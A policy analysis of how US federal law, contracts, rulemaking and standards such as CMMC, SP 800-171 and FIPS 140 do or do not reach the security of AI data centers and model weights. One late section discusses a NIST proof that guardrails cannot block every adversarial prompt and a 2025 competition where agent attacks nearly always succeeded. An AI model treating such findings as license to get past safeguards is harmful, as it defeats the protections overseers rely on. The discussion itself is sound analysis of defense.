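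In June a House member proposed an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) for a program, involving CAISI, to build highly secure data centers and test them against the kinds of attacks foreign governments could mount. The program would also assess whether existing security frameworks are good enough for AI that handles classified work. A prototype wouldn't impose requirements on private companies, but it could give NIST evidence about which controls work, and agencies would find tested controls easier to defend in contracts.

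The House also approved limits on foreign-made components in commercial data centers on land leased from the military. The Army warned that the limits could jeopardize more than $1.3 billion in planned private investment, according to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026). The objection shows the weakness of using land leases to impose requirements, since a builder who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere, and the agency leasing out the land may then side with the builder.

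None of these proposals was law when the two chambers each released a version of the final bill on December 8, 2026. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the chambers had not yet settled all their disagreements.

### A company with no federal contract

Suppose an American company trains a leading model in a data center it owns in Ohio. The land is private, the company bought its chips in the United States, and it has no federal contract.

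| Route | Does it reach the company? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | No | Selling a cloud service to an agency |
| Defense clause 252.204-7012 | No | Handling defense information, even as a subcontractor |
| False Claims Act | No | Claiming federal money |
| Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act | No | Developing or hosting AI for the Defense Department |
| Conditions on chip exports | No | Building abroad with American chips |
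| Conditions in federal leases | No | Building on federal land |
| Ohio's breach law | Only as an optional defense | Nothing, for model weights |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes, if the company is large enough and does business there | Falling below the revenue or computing threshold |
| Federal Trade Commission | Only if the company deceives customers | Making promises about security and breaking them |

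No federal route in the table requires this company to follow a NIST document in its own training hall. California's law comes closest, but it requires the company to follow a plan the company writes itself. Customers and insurers could demand more in private contracts, but a bank that uses a chatbot cares mainly about its own data and may not ask how the company protects its model weights.

Even a willing inspector would have trouble knowing what to check. The Foundation for American Innovation found that AI companies either treat their training sites like ordinary data centers or improvise their own controls, with no consistent way to show that those controls work.

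In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law giving the president powers over industry for national defense, to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government. They had to describe the physical and computer security measures protecting their model weights, whether or not they had a federal contract. The order set no minimum level of security, so a company with poor protection could have complied by reporting it truthfully. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

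Unlike the company in Ohio, most of the leading AI companies sell to the government. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Section 1513 could therefore matter a good deal if the department reads it broadly. But contracts can end, and the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the terms of theirs in February 2026. A $200 million contract is also small compared with the cost of a large AI data center. If the security terms required rebuilding one, a company might reasonably give up the contract.

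## Why federal rules take years

A federal agency could write a rule that requires large AI developers, including the company in Ohio, to protect their model weights, whether or not they sell anything to the government. But an important rule usually takes several years, and the agency often works on it for more than half of that time before the public sees a proposal.

Agencies usually make rules through notice and comment, a procedure set by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments, and then publishes a final rule with a short explanation. *Justice Denied* (2013), Senate subcommittee testimony by University of Texas law professor Thomas McGarity, describes how Congress, presidents and courts have added steps to a process that was meant to be fairly simple. Each added step has defenders because it protects somebody from a careless or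 overreaching agency.

### Authority and drafting

Regulations generally start with an act of Congress that gives the agency its power, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* explains. This keeps unelected officials from making law on their own. Nobody can predict how long this step will take, because Congress may act within a year of a disaster or not at all.

Agencies used to be able to base many rules on vague statutes. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can consider the agency's view but don't have to follow it.

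Congress can still leave decisions to an agency if the law makes that clear. If a new law told the Commerce Department to set appropriate security requirements for buildings that hold model weights, the department would have broad discretion. Courts would still mostly respect its technical judgment on questions such as how many people must approve a copy of the weights. A rule based on an older law about national defense or telecommunications would be much riskier. The Ohio company could argue that Congress had never heard of model weights when it passed that law, and a judge wouldn't have to accept the government's reading of it. Agencies may therefore spend longer on their legal arguments or wait for a new statute.

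Once an agency has the authority to make a rule, a team of engineers, economists, lawyers and policy staff drafts it. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) cites officials who said that staff sometimes work on an issue for years before a rule officially begins. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts 14 internal milestones between the start of a non-routine rule and its proposal. Some of this work is hard to avoid, since an agency that had never dealt with an AI data center would have to learn how one works before it could write requirements that operators could meet.

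### Economic analysis and the ten-for-one order

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of significant rules. They must do a fuller analysis when a rule is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The analysis protects the public from rules that cost more than they are worth. Companies are spending so much on AI data centers that a rule that raised building costs even slightly would pass the threshold.

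The benefits of a rule on model weights would be much harder to estimate than the costs. An economist would need to know how often foreign governments would steal a model with and without the rule, and how much harm each theft would do. There is little good data on this, because many thefts may never become known.

The Regulatory Flexibility Act also requires agencies to consider how a rule would affect small businesses. Officials told GAO that this law and the Paperwork Reduction Act took more of their resources than the newer OMB requirements. None of the agencies could provide records of the staff time they had spent on a particular rule, but EPA could identify some outside costs. It had spent more than $13 million on expert panels, public meetings, travel and analysis for a group of seven drinking-water rules.

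To stop rules from piling up on businesses, President Trump issued Executive Order 14192 in January 2025. It requires an agency that proposes a rule to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal and to offset the new rule's costs. Repealing a rule generally takes notice and comment too, so an agency may have to start several other proceedings to finish the one it wants. The order exempts rules issued for military, national security, homeland security and foreign affairs functions. A rule meant to keep foreign spies away from model weights would have a good claim to the exemption, but OMB oversees the order and could disagree.

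### White House review and paperwork clearance

OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) normally reviews a significant rule twice, once before the agency proposes it and again before the agency issues the final version. The reviewers check that the rule fits the president's priorities and give other agencies a chance to object. The Defense and Energy Departments would probably have many comments on a data-center rule.

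Executive Order 12866 generally gives OIRA 90 days for each review. The Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says* put the typical time in 2009 at 60 days, with some reviews lasting 120 days or longer. Informal discussions before the agency submits its draft don't count toward the limit. OIRA reviewed 12 of the rules that GAO studied, and its reviews led to changes in 10 of them, including changes to the text of five rules. After one review, the government required makers of dietary supplements to keep samples for two years instead of three.

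Independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to be exempt from this review, which may be one reason they were faster. President Trump extended the review to most of their rules in February 2025.

The Paperwork Reduction Act protects people and companies from pointless forms. An agency needs OMB's approval to collect the same information from ten or more of them, and it usually has to invite comments for 60 days and then for another 30. OMB assumes that any general rule meets the threshold of ten, so the agency couldn't skip this step even though there are only a handful of leading AI developers. The agency can complete most of the approval process while it takes comments on the rule, so the delay is small if it plans ahead. If it doesn't, companies can ignore the form without penalty until OMB approves it.

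### Comments, the final rule and lawsuits

The 1946 act sets no minimum comment period, but Executive Order 12866 recommends at least 60 days in most cases. Comments let the people a rule will affect point out its mistakes. The agency must then answer every significant objection, which can take far longer than collecting the comments. In June 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an EPA air-pollution rule because the agency had probably failed to answer one important objection properly.

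Courts can also throw out a final rule that differs too much from the proposal, because the public had no fair chance to comment on the changes. Agencies therefore try to have a rule nearly finished before they propose it. Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, blames court decisions for most of the long wait before a proposal (Pierce, 2014, *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*).

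A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days for a major one. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a rule by passing a resolution that the president signs, and the agency may not issue substantially the same rule again without a new law. Congress canceled one rule this way in the act's first 20 years, then 16 in 2017 and 2018. One of the rules canceled in 2017 required internet providers to take reasonable steps to protect customers' data.

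Companies can also sue. A court can cancel a rule if the agency exceeded its authority or reasoned badly, and the case may take a year or more. But an agency that loses can often still recover at least part of its policy. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) describes a study by William Jordan of 61 cases from 1985 to 1995 in which the main federal appeals court for regulation sent rules back to agencies. The agencies did so in all but five cases, often by explaining the policy better.

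### How long rules take

GAO's 2009 study is the most useful source on the whole process because it tried to count the time before a rule was proposed. GAO randomly selected 16 major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008, and the agencies estimated when they had started each one. The rules took just over four years on average, with a range from eight months to nearly 14 years. SEC rules averaged just over one year, Department of Transportation rules just over three, EPA rules five and a half, and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules seven.

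Sixteen rules is a small sample, and GAO cautioned that it did not represent all agencies or rules. Two FDA rules that each took more than ten years raise the average. The median is about three years and five months.

Scholars have argued about the cause of such delays since the early 1990s. McGarity (1992) warned in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* that agencies were looking for ways around a process heavy with procedures, analysis and outside review. Lawyers call the hardening of the process *ossification*. In later testimony, McGarity cited the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose work on health standards "came to a complete halt in 2001". OSHA proposed no important new health standard until August 2013, when it proposed one for silica dust.

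Jason and Susan Yackee tested the theory with far more data. They collected about 2,800 rules the Interior Department proposed from 1950 to 1990, along with its final rules, and compared the years before and after 1976, when ossification had supposedly set in. The department issued over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period and still completed about 88 percent of its proposals. It did become slower, and the share of successful proposals it finished within a year fell from about 90 percent to 65 percent. Even so, it finished about 90 percent within two years, and fewer than 1 percent of its rules took five years or more.

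The extra time gave the public fuller explanations of agencies' decisions. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency had begun to answer comments. In a 1959 rule, officials said only that they had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986 the service wrote nearly 6,000 words about the comments on a rule for signs and structures in a park opposite the White House.

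Pierce objects that the Yackees measured time only from the proposal and counted mostly routine rules. Pierce says studies that include the work before the proposal find a total of six to eight years. McGarity replied similarly in 2013, conceding that the process works reasonably well for minor rules and even for many major ones. The complaint was about "high stakes" rules, such as those that set up a new program or that wealthy companies are prepared to fight.

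| Source | Rules counted | Clock starts at | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department, 1976–1990 | Proposal | 65% within one year, about 90% within two |
| GAO | 16 significant rules, 2006–2008 | Proposal | About 20 months on average |
| GAO | The same 16 rules | Start of work | Just over 4 years on average |
| Pierce | Studies that include work before the proposal | Start of work | 6 to 8 years |

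The figures for the two sets of rules are much closer when both are measured from proposal to final text. The 16 rules GAO picked took an average of about 20 months, and half took about a year or less. That is fairly close to the Interior Department's record, even though GAO's rules were more important.

Much of the remaining difference between estimates comes from which rules each study counts. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen that covered only rules with a large economic effect. Those rules took about two and a half years from their first listing in the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four at EPA. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* found a median of 13 months for a wider set of rules, but OSHA finished only four rules, which took an average of ten years from proposal to completion.

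Neither side's data include the rules that agencies never tried to write. GAO picked only finished rules, and the Yackees left withdrawn ones out of their timings. If an agency gives up on a subject because the process looks hopeless, as OSHA may have done, the statistics on speed don't reflect it. The Yackees acknowledge that they could not test for this.

The Yackees are probably right about the typical rule, and McGarity and Pierce are probably right about contested ones. A security rule for AI data centers would almost certainly be contested, because it would set up a new program that some of the world's richest companies would have to pay for.

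### CMMC, 2019 to 2025

The Defense Department announced CMMC, its security certification for contractors, in 2019. The work started quickly, and the first version, with five levels of security, came out in January 2020. In September the department issued a rule that took effect on November 30, before the department had considered any public comments.

The Biden administration took office two months later and reviewed the program. Contractors, especially small ones, had complained about the cost. In November 2021 the department announced a simpler version with three levels, let many contractors keep assessing themselves, and stopped putting the certification into contracts until it had written new rules.

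That took another four years. In December 2023, the department proposed a rule to set up the program, and it finished that rule in October 2024. In August 2024, it proposed a second rule, needed to put the requirement into contracts, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2025). The final version of the second rule came out on September 10, 2025, and took effect on November 10. It still had the case number 2019-D041, as Rayburn (2025) reports in *CMMC Is Official*.

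Even then, the department gave itself three years to phase in the requirement. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) dates the third phase, which adds the highest level, to November 2027. The requirement will cover all applicable contracts in November 2028, nine years after the announcement. Writing the security controls took up little of this time, because NIST had published them in SP 800-171 before the program began.

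### The incident-reporting rule, 2022 to now

In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The law directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of the Department of Homeland Security unconnected to NIST's CAISI, to write a rule on incident reporting. Under the rule, companies in critical industries will have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

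Congress made several of the hardest decisions itself, including those two time limits, and gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published the proposal in April 2024, roughly on time, and estimated that the rule would cover more than 300,000 organizations. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, less work and a better fit with other reporting rules, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

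CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finalize the cyber incident reporting rule. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) also mentions scheduling problems caused by a Department of Homeland Security shutdown. In September 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network, 2026, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*).

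CISA sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and it was still there on November 10, more than four and a half years after Congress passed the law. The usual 90-day review period ends on December 30. The law firm Wiley Rein told clients in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the review was a last chance to press for changes. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

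### Slow procedure and changes of policy

CMMC took about six and a half years to get into contracts, only partly because of procedure. The department spent the first two and a half years on a version it then dropped. If it had kept that version, contractors might have been getting certificates several years earlier, under a more expensive program.

CIRCIA is a better test of how procedure slows a rule because nobody reversed the law. The officials who took over in January 2025 had their own ideas about the rule's scope, but Congress had already settled its main purpose. The rule has still taken longer than the average rule in GAO's study. A deadline in the law probably helped CISA publish the proposal on time but had no obvious effect on the timing of the final rule. Pierce observes that agencies rarely meet such deadlines.

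The two causes are hard to separate from outside. A rule may sit in an office for a year because an economist is working on the analysis, or because senior officials can't agree on what they want. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) warns that policy uncertainty or disagreement inside an agency can look like delay by the White House. It cites a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and the time a rule took. The Yackees' *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), which covers all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, similarly found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up at first, though the effect could fade or reverse as a proposal got older.

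Slow rulemaking also makes it more likely that policy will change before a rule is finished. An average rule takes four years, as long as a presidential term, so a president who starts one in their second year will leave it to the next president unless they win reelection. GAO noted that after every change of party in the White House since 1981, the new administration had recommended delaying its predecessor's last rules to review them.

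In September 2024 BIS, the export control agency, proposed an AI security rule that would have required AI developers to regularly file the reports called for in President Biden's 2023 order. President Trump revoked the order four months later, and BIS does not appear to have finished the rule.

A finished rule is much harder to undo, because the next administration generally has to go through notice and comment to repeal it and give reasons that will hold up in court. That stability matters a lot to a company deciding whether to shield the walls of a data center it will use for 20 years.

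### Lawful shortcuts

Agencies can often skip some of these steps. GAO examined a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010 and estimated that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules without first publishing a proposal. They most often cited *good cause*, an exception in the 1946 act for cases where notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest.

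Courts read the exception narrowly and are skeptical of an emergency that an agency has known about for years. That would be a problem for a rule on model weights, because officials have discussed the threat in public since at least 2023, and a judge might ask why they couldn't have taken comments in the meantime. An actual theft would make the argument for an emergency much stronger, but the rule would then come too late to protect the stolen model.

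An *interim final rule* takes effect first, and the agency asks for comments afterward. The agency still needs good cause or another exception to issue one. McGarity dislikes these rules because an agency may never issue the final version, and the interim text can stay in force for years without anyone answering the comments. The first CMMC rule shows a different risk. The department got a binding text quickly, but it heard many of the contractors' objections only after committing to the design.

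The 1946 act also exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, data and technology across the border were a foreign affairs function. Courts don't have to agree, and some have asked for evidence that taking comments would harm foreign relations. A rule on locks and passwords at a private building in Ohio would have little to do with diplomacy, even if its purpose was to stop foreign spies.

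Government contracts are also exempt from the act's notice-and-comment procedure, but a separate law requires agencies to take comments on important purchasing rules. Agencies can postpone taking comments only in urgent circumstances, as the Defense Department did for CMMC in 2020.

Some agencies try to avoid rulemaking by reinterpreting an existing rule. In March 2023, EPA told states in a memorandum that their regular inspections of water systems had to cover cybersecurity. Three states sued, a court blocked the memorandum in July, and EPA withdrew it in October, leaving water systems with no new federal requirement.

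Congress can authorize a faster process by statute. For example, the Transportation Security Administration may issue urgent security directives without taking comments. In May 2021, three weeks after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, the agency ordered major pipeline companies to report cyber incidents. No agency appears to have a similar power over AI data centers.

Export-control law is the broadest existing shortcut. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of BIS's work from the notice-and-comment procedure and from the usual kind of lawsuit against a rule, so BIS could issue the AI Diffusion Rule without proposing it first. But the agency's power is limited to exports, which include sending chips or controlled technology abroad and showing that technology to a foreign employee in the United States. BIS would have no general power to set security requirements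 for an American company that kept its weights in the United States and let only Americans work on them.

Rules made this way are also easy to cancel, as the AI Diffusion Rule was. A company that had started building guardhouses to comply would have had no way to get its money back.

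## Keeping a binding standard current

If an agency takes four years to write a security rule for data centers, the rule may be out of date by the time it is finished. The agency can update it, but an update is also a rule and goes through most of the same steps. If the technical details are in a NIST document, NIST can revise that document without changing what the law requires.

### Why a rule names one edition

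An agency can make a NIST document binding by naming it in a rule instead of copying in the text. The law then treats the text as part of the rule. Lawyers call this *incorporation by reference*. It keeps hundreds of pages out of the regulations, and companies that already follow the document don't have to learn a second version of it.

The rule must identify the document by title, date and edition. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), approval covers only that edition, not later amendments or revisions. To adopt a newer edition, the agency must publish a notice and amend its regulation.

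One reason is fair notice. If a rule required "the latest version" of a NIST standard, a data center that had been complying could be breaking the law overnight because NIST had published a new version.

The other reason is that Congress gives particular agencies the power to make rules, and those agencies must answer comments and weigh costs. A rule that adopted every new revision automatically would let NIST's staff change what private companies must do, a power Congress has not given them. The White House can accept automatic updates for federal agencies, as it does with SP 800-53, because it is in charge of them. Automatic adoption would probably also slow NIST down, since companies would fight over every edit.

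Contracts can be more flexible. They can require whichever version is current when the government asks for bids, because a company can read that version before it agrees to the contract.

### Two revisions of SP 800-171

The Defense Department's main security clause, 252.204-7012, worked this way until May 2, 2024. That day the department issued a *class deviation*, an order telling its contracting officers to depart from the usual regulation in a whole class of contracts. They had to require Revision 2 of SP 800-171, from February 2020, even if NIST published a newer version. NIST released Revision 3 twelve days later and withdrew Revision 2.

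The Defense Department wanted "to provide industry time for a more deliberate transition", as quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Lockheed Martin's *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 DOD Class Deviation* told suppliers that they could keep implementing Revision 2 for now.

The October 2024 rule that set up CMMC also specified Revision 2, five months after NIST had replaced it with Revision 3. The department may have had little choice by then. It had proposed the rule before Revision 3 was final, and a late switch could have invited a lawsuit claiming that the final rule differed too much from the proposal.

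In Revision 3, NIST reduced the number of requirements from 110 to 97, mostly by merging requirements rather than dropping them, according to Petronella Technology Group's *NIST SP 800-171 Rev 3 Explained*. NIST also added sections on planning, buying systems and services, and supply-chain risk. Snodgrass (2026), in *CMMC Update*, a newsletter by a certified CMMC assessor, estimates that the new version takes about 30 percent more work.

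Changing the version also means changing the department's scoring scale, on which MORSECORP falsely reported 104, because the scale depends on the 110 requirements of Revision 2. Assessors then need new training and instructions on what to look for.

The department has not yet resolved the mismatch. Its planned amendment would set a deadline for moving to Revision 3, but the amendment's July 2026 target date passed without a rule, according to Reinhart's *CMMC and NIST Rev 3 What Defense Contractors Should Know*. On July 13 the department suspended the next phase of CMMC, which would have added more outside assessments from November. It still enforces Revision 2 through self-assessments and some government-led checks, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) reports that a September order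 made the suspension binding on contracting officers. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for the program (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)), but no rule adopting Revision 3 appears to have followed.

Civilian agencies are moving to Revision 3 sooner. In January 2026 the General Services Administration issued a guide that uses it, according to Mondaq's *Surprise GSA Releases New Cybersecurity Requirements*. In June the council that writes the government's general purchasing rules proposed Revision 3 for contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information, 17 months after proposing Revision 2. The new proposal drew 96 comments and was not yet final when Secureframe's *The FAR CUI Rule* described it. A company that sells to both the Pentagon and a civilian agency may therefore have to satisfy two revisions of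 the same document.

The civilian proposal would also lock in one edition of the standard. Cozen O'Connor's *Start Spreading the News* (2026) notes that contractors would not have to follow later NIST updates unless the government revised the regulation. The same problem could recur with Revision 4.

The old revision still has value, because a company as far from meeting it as MORSECORP was would gain far more from following it than from getting a new one. An outdated edition would be a bigger problem in an AI data center, where the equipment changes quickly.

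### FIPS 140 and the pace of AI chips

FIPS 140 covers *cryptographic modules*, the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages the keys. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must use modules that have passed NIST's validation program. NIST published the second version, FIPS 140-2, in May 2001. The Secretary of Commerce approved its replacement, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019, almost 18 years later.

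The changeover then took another seven and a half years. The validation program stopped taking most new FIPS 140-2 modules in September 2021, according to Encryption Consulting, a security firm. Under NIST's timetable, agencies could put modules with active FIPS 140-2 certificates into new systems until September 21, 2026, when the certificates were to move to a "Historical List". AMP's *FIPS 140-2 Expiration Date* explains that some existing installations could stay in use after that date.

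NIST helps run the validation program, so it did not have to wait for another agency to write a rule. Much of the delay was deliberate, to give manufacturers time to redesign their products and get them tested. The review queue added to the delay, and one Intel module waited 250 days for its review to begin, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has announced a new generation about every two years: the A100 in May 2020, the H100 in March 2022, Blackwell in March 2024 and Rubin in January 2026.

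| Interval | Length | Nvidia generations announced in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of FIPS 140-3 to the cutoff for FIPS 140-2 | 7 years 6 months | Four |
| Publication of SP 800-171 Revision 2 to December 2026, when it still binds defense contractors | 6 years 10 months | Four |
| Publication of Revision 3 to December 2026, with no CMMC rule adopting it | More than 2 years 6 months | One |

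New chips can make new protections possible. The H100 was Nvidia's first AI chip with confidential computing, so a rule finalized in 2021 could not sensibly have required that feature. The buildings change too. Operators typically put H100s in servers of eight, often cooled by air, while Nvidia's best-known Blackwell system has 72 chips in one liquid-cooled rack. An inspection checklist written for the older design might omit the coolant pumps.

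Other requirements age slowly. A shielded wall or a rule that two people must be present should work as well in 2035 as it does now. Operators also keep chips for several years, so a rule has to cover both old and new equipment.

### Requirements stated as outcomes

A performance standard, the kind OMB prefers, can last longer than a rule that prescribes a method. Suppose a rule limits the data leaving a weight enclave to one megabit per second, so that stealing a one-terabyte model takes about 93 days. If the company compresses the model to half that size, stealing it takes only about 46 days, but the company still complies. A rule requiring that any theft take at least 90 days would force the company to lower the limit, without an amendment.

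This example works because an inspector can measure the data rate and divide. Many other outcomes are much vaguer. If a rule required protection "adequate against a foreign intelligence service", two competent inspectors could disagree about the same building, and the company might not learn who was right until after a theft.

Vagueness also makes penalties harder to defend, because a court may cancel a fine if the company could not reasonably have known what the rule required. It weakens False Claims Act cases too, since it is easier to show that a company lied about a numerical score than about whether its security was "adequate". NIST moved toward precision in Revision 3, which Smithers' *Whatever Happened to NIST SP 800-171r3* describes as more granular than Revision 2.

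### Annexes and separate values

A binding standard can also keep its main duties in a stable core and put the technical details in an annex that is easier to update. FIPS 140-2 lasted so long partly because NIST kept its lists of approved algorithms in annexes and could change them without replacing the standard. Ignyte, a compliance company, gives the example of requiring "an approved encryption algorithm" without naming one. That wording stays current only if someone maintains the list of approved algorithms.

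An annex that binds private companies is part of the law, so changing it would normally take notice and comment unless Congress authorized a faster procedure. The agency could not easily avoid this by putting the details in its own handbook, because the Office of the Federal Register assumes that an agency's own publication is unsuitable for incorporation by reference. A faster procedure would also make it harder for companies to plan, since a change to the annex could require an operator to buy different chips for a data center it had just finished building.

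NIST can also leave blanks for agencies to fill in, such as how soon a company must install a security update. Revision 3 has 88 of these *organization-defined parameters*, and the Defense Department set values for all of them in April 2025, according to SSE's *NIST 800-171 Rev.3 Draft*. The blanks let an agency tighten a number without asking NIST to revise the whole document. But different agencies may choose different numbers, and a company that serves several of them would have to meet the strictest or run separate systems.

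The values in the blanks can also become fixed. Snodgrass found that the June 2026 civilian proposal includes the Defense Department's values, without a new analysis of what Revision 3 would cost. If the final rule keeps those values, changing one for civilian contractors will probably take another rule. That may be fairer to the companies, which would get a chance to object, but it would make updates much slower than the blanks were meant to allow.

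The same package of proposals would add a review of purchasing rules every four years, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Regular reviews would at least stop officials from forgetting about an old edition of a standard. But Nvidia would probably announce two generations of chips between reviews, and the agency would have to write any changes after each review.

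### Continuous monitoring and NIST's proof

A certificate shows that a company met the requirements when someone checked. CMMC's second level allows three years between self-assessments, but the company must state each year that it still complies. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants the program to be more dynamic and to rely less on checks at a single point in time. The suspension of outside assessments doesn't achieve that by itself, because a self-assessment is also a check at a single point in time and is less independent.

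On June 9, 2026, NIST argued for continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems, based on a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists. According to NIST, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can stop every *adversarial prompt*, a request written to make an AI model break its rules. NIST recommended that companies constantly search for new attacks, update their defenses, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

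The proof in Vassilev (2025), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, is narrower. It adapts a 1974 result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin about the shortest computer program that can print a given text. A very short program can print the letter A a million times, but a program that prints a million random letters must be about as long as the text.

Suppose a checker could verify, for some forbidden prompt, that every program that prints it is longer than *n* bits. Someone could then write a program that searches all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts such a proof. The program would need some fixed instructions plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits. For a large *n*, the program would be much shorter than *n* bits, yet it would print a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction,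 so a reliable checker cannot verify such a statement when *n* is large enough, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of a program, not whether a prompt is harmful. A guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that prints it, and Vassilev's argument uses prompts that the policy already blocks. A filter that refused every prompt would be useless, but it would stop every attack even though Chaitin's limit still applied. The theorem therefore doesn't establish NIST's broader conclusion that some prompt will always get through.

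That conclusion is probably right for useful systems anyway. Vassilev cites a large public competition in 2025 in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. Modern models also accept far too many possible prompts for a company to test them all. But this evidence is empirical, and so is the case for constant updates, which Vassilev says only "may be effective".

The proof also doesn't cover firmware, locks or staff. In NIST's July draft on AI data centers, it is most relevant to the advice to screen prompts at the gateway. The case for monitoring the rest of the building is that attackers keep learning and the equipment keeps changing, which doesn't depend on Gödel's or Chaitin's results.

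Continuous monitoring is expensive because skilled people have to investigate what it finds. Its records would also show a spy which weaknesses the company had not yet fixed. It can also make violations harder to define, because a large data center will nearly always have some known weakness, and a rule that treated each one as an offense would put operators in breach nearly all the time.

A regulator could limit penalties to companies that hide a serious weakness or fail to fix it by a deadline. CMMC already gives contractors 180 days to close some gaps after an assessment, though that would be far too long for a flaw that let someone copy model weights. A shorter deadline would give the regulator something definite to enforce, but the time would be counted only from when someone found the weakness. A company that wanted to avoid penalties would therefore have a reason not to look very hard.

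## How responsibility is divided among agencies

At least nine federal bodies have some power over the security of AI data centers. Each covers part of the problem, such as one kind of computer system, contract or shipment. None has general power to require a company to protect the model weights in a data center it uses only for its own models.

### What each body can do

NIST appears twice in the table because its laboratory writes security documents while CAISSI mostly tests models.

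| Body | Main power | Limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | Writes security standards and guidelines for civilian agencies | Cannot inspect or fine anyone | A company can ignore its advice |
| CAISSI | Tests models that developers agree to share | Cannot demand a model | A model can do well in every test and still be in a badly guarded building |
| CISA | Orders civilian agencies to fix security flaws | Mostly limited to advising companies | A company can leave a known flaw unfixed |
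| NSA | Oversees the security of national security systems and gathers intelligence on foreign attackers | Has no such authority over other systems | A company may never hear of a threat because the evidence is secret |
| Committee on National Security Systems | Sets security policy for national security systems | Covers no other systems | A commercial hall next door to a classified one |
| Defense Department | Puts security terms in its contracts | A company can turn the contract down | Copies of a model that the contract doesn't cover |
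| Energy Department | Runs the national laboratories and can lease out its land | Controls only its own sites, contractors and tenants | Data centers on private land |
| BIS | Controls exports of chips and technology | Has little say over security inside the United States | Weights that stay in the country and that only Americans handle |
| OMB | Tells agencies to apply NIST's documents, and reviews their budgets and rules | Can give orders only to agencies | Work that a company does for itself |
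| Director of National Intelligence | Coordinates the spy agencies and sets their rules for protecting secrets | Cannot direct a company that does no classified work | Commercial staff without security clearances |

CISA's strongest tool is the *binding operational directive*, an order to civilian agencies to deal with a security problem. CISA can't issue one to a company, the Defense Department or the spy agencies. It mostly offers companies warnings, advice and free services.

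The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) brings together officials from across the government. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) traces it to the 1990 directive that limited NSA's authority to national security systems. CNSS has adopted NIST's catalog of controls, SP 800-53, with its own baselines. NIST's work therefore reaches military and intelligence data centers, but CNSS decides how it applies there.

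BIS has a separate power over imports, which lets it ban transactions in technology from companies controlled by China, Russia and other governments that the United States treats as adversaries. In 2024 it used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. It could also use the power to ban some data-center equipment, but not to tell a company how many people must approve copying the weights.

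NSA might learn from a secret source that a foreign intelligence service has altered the firmware in a batch of baseboard management controllers, the small computers that let administrators run servers remotely. Some of the controllers could be in military data centers, some at the Department of Agriculture, and some at the company in Ohio that has no federal contract.

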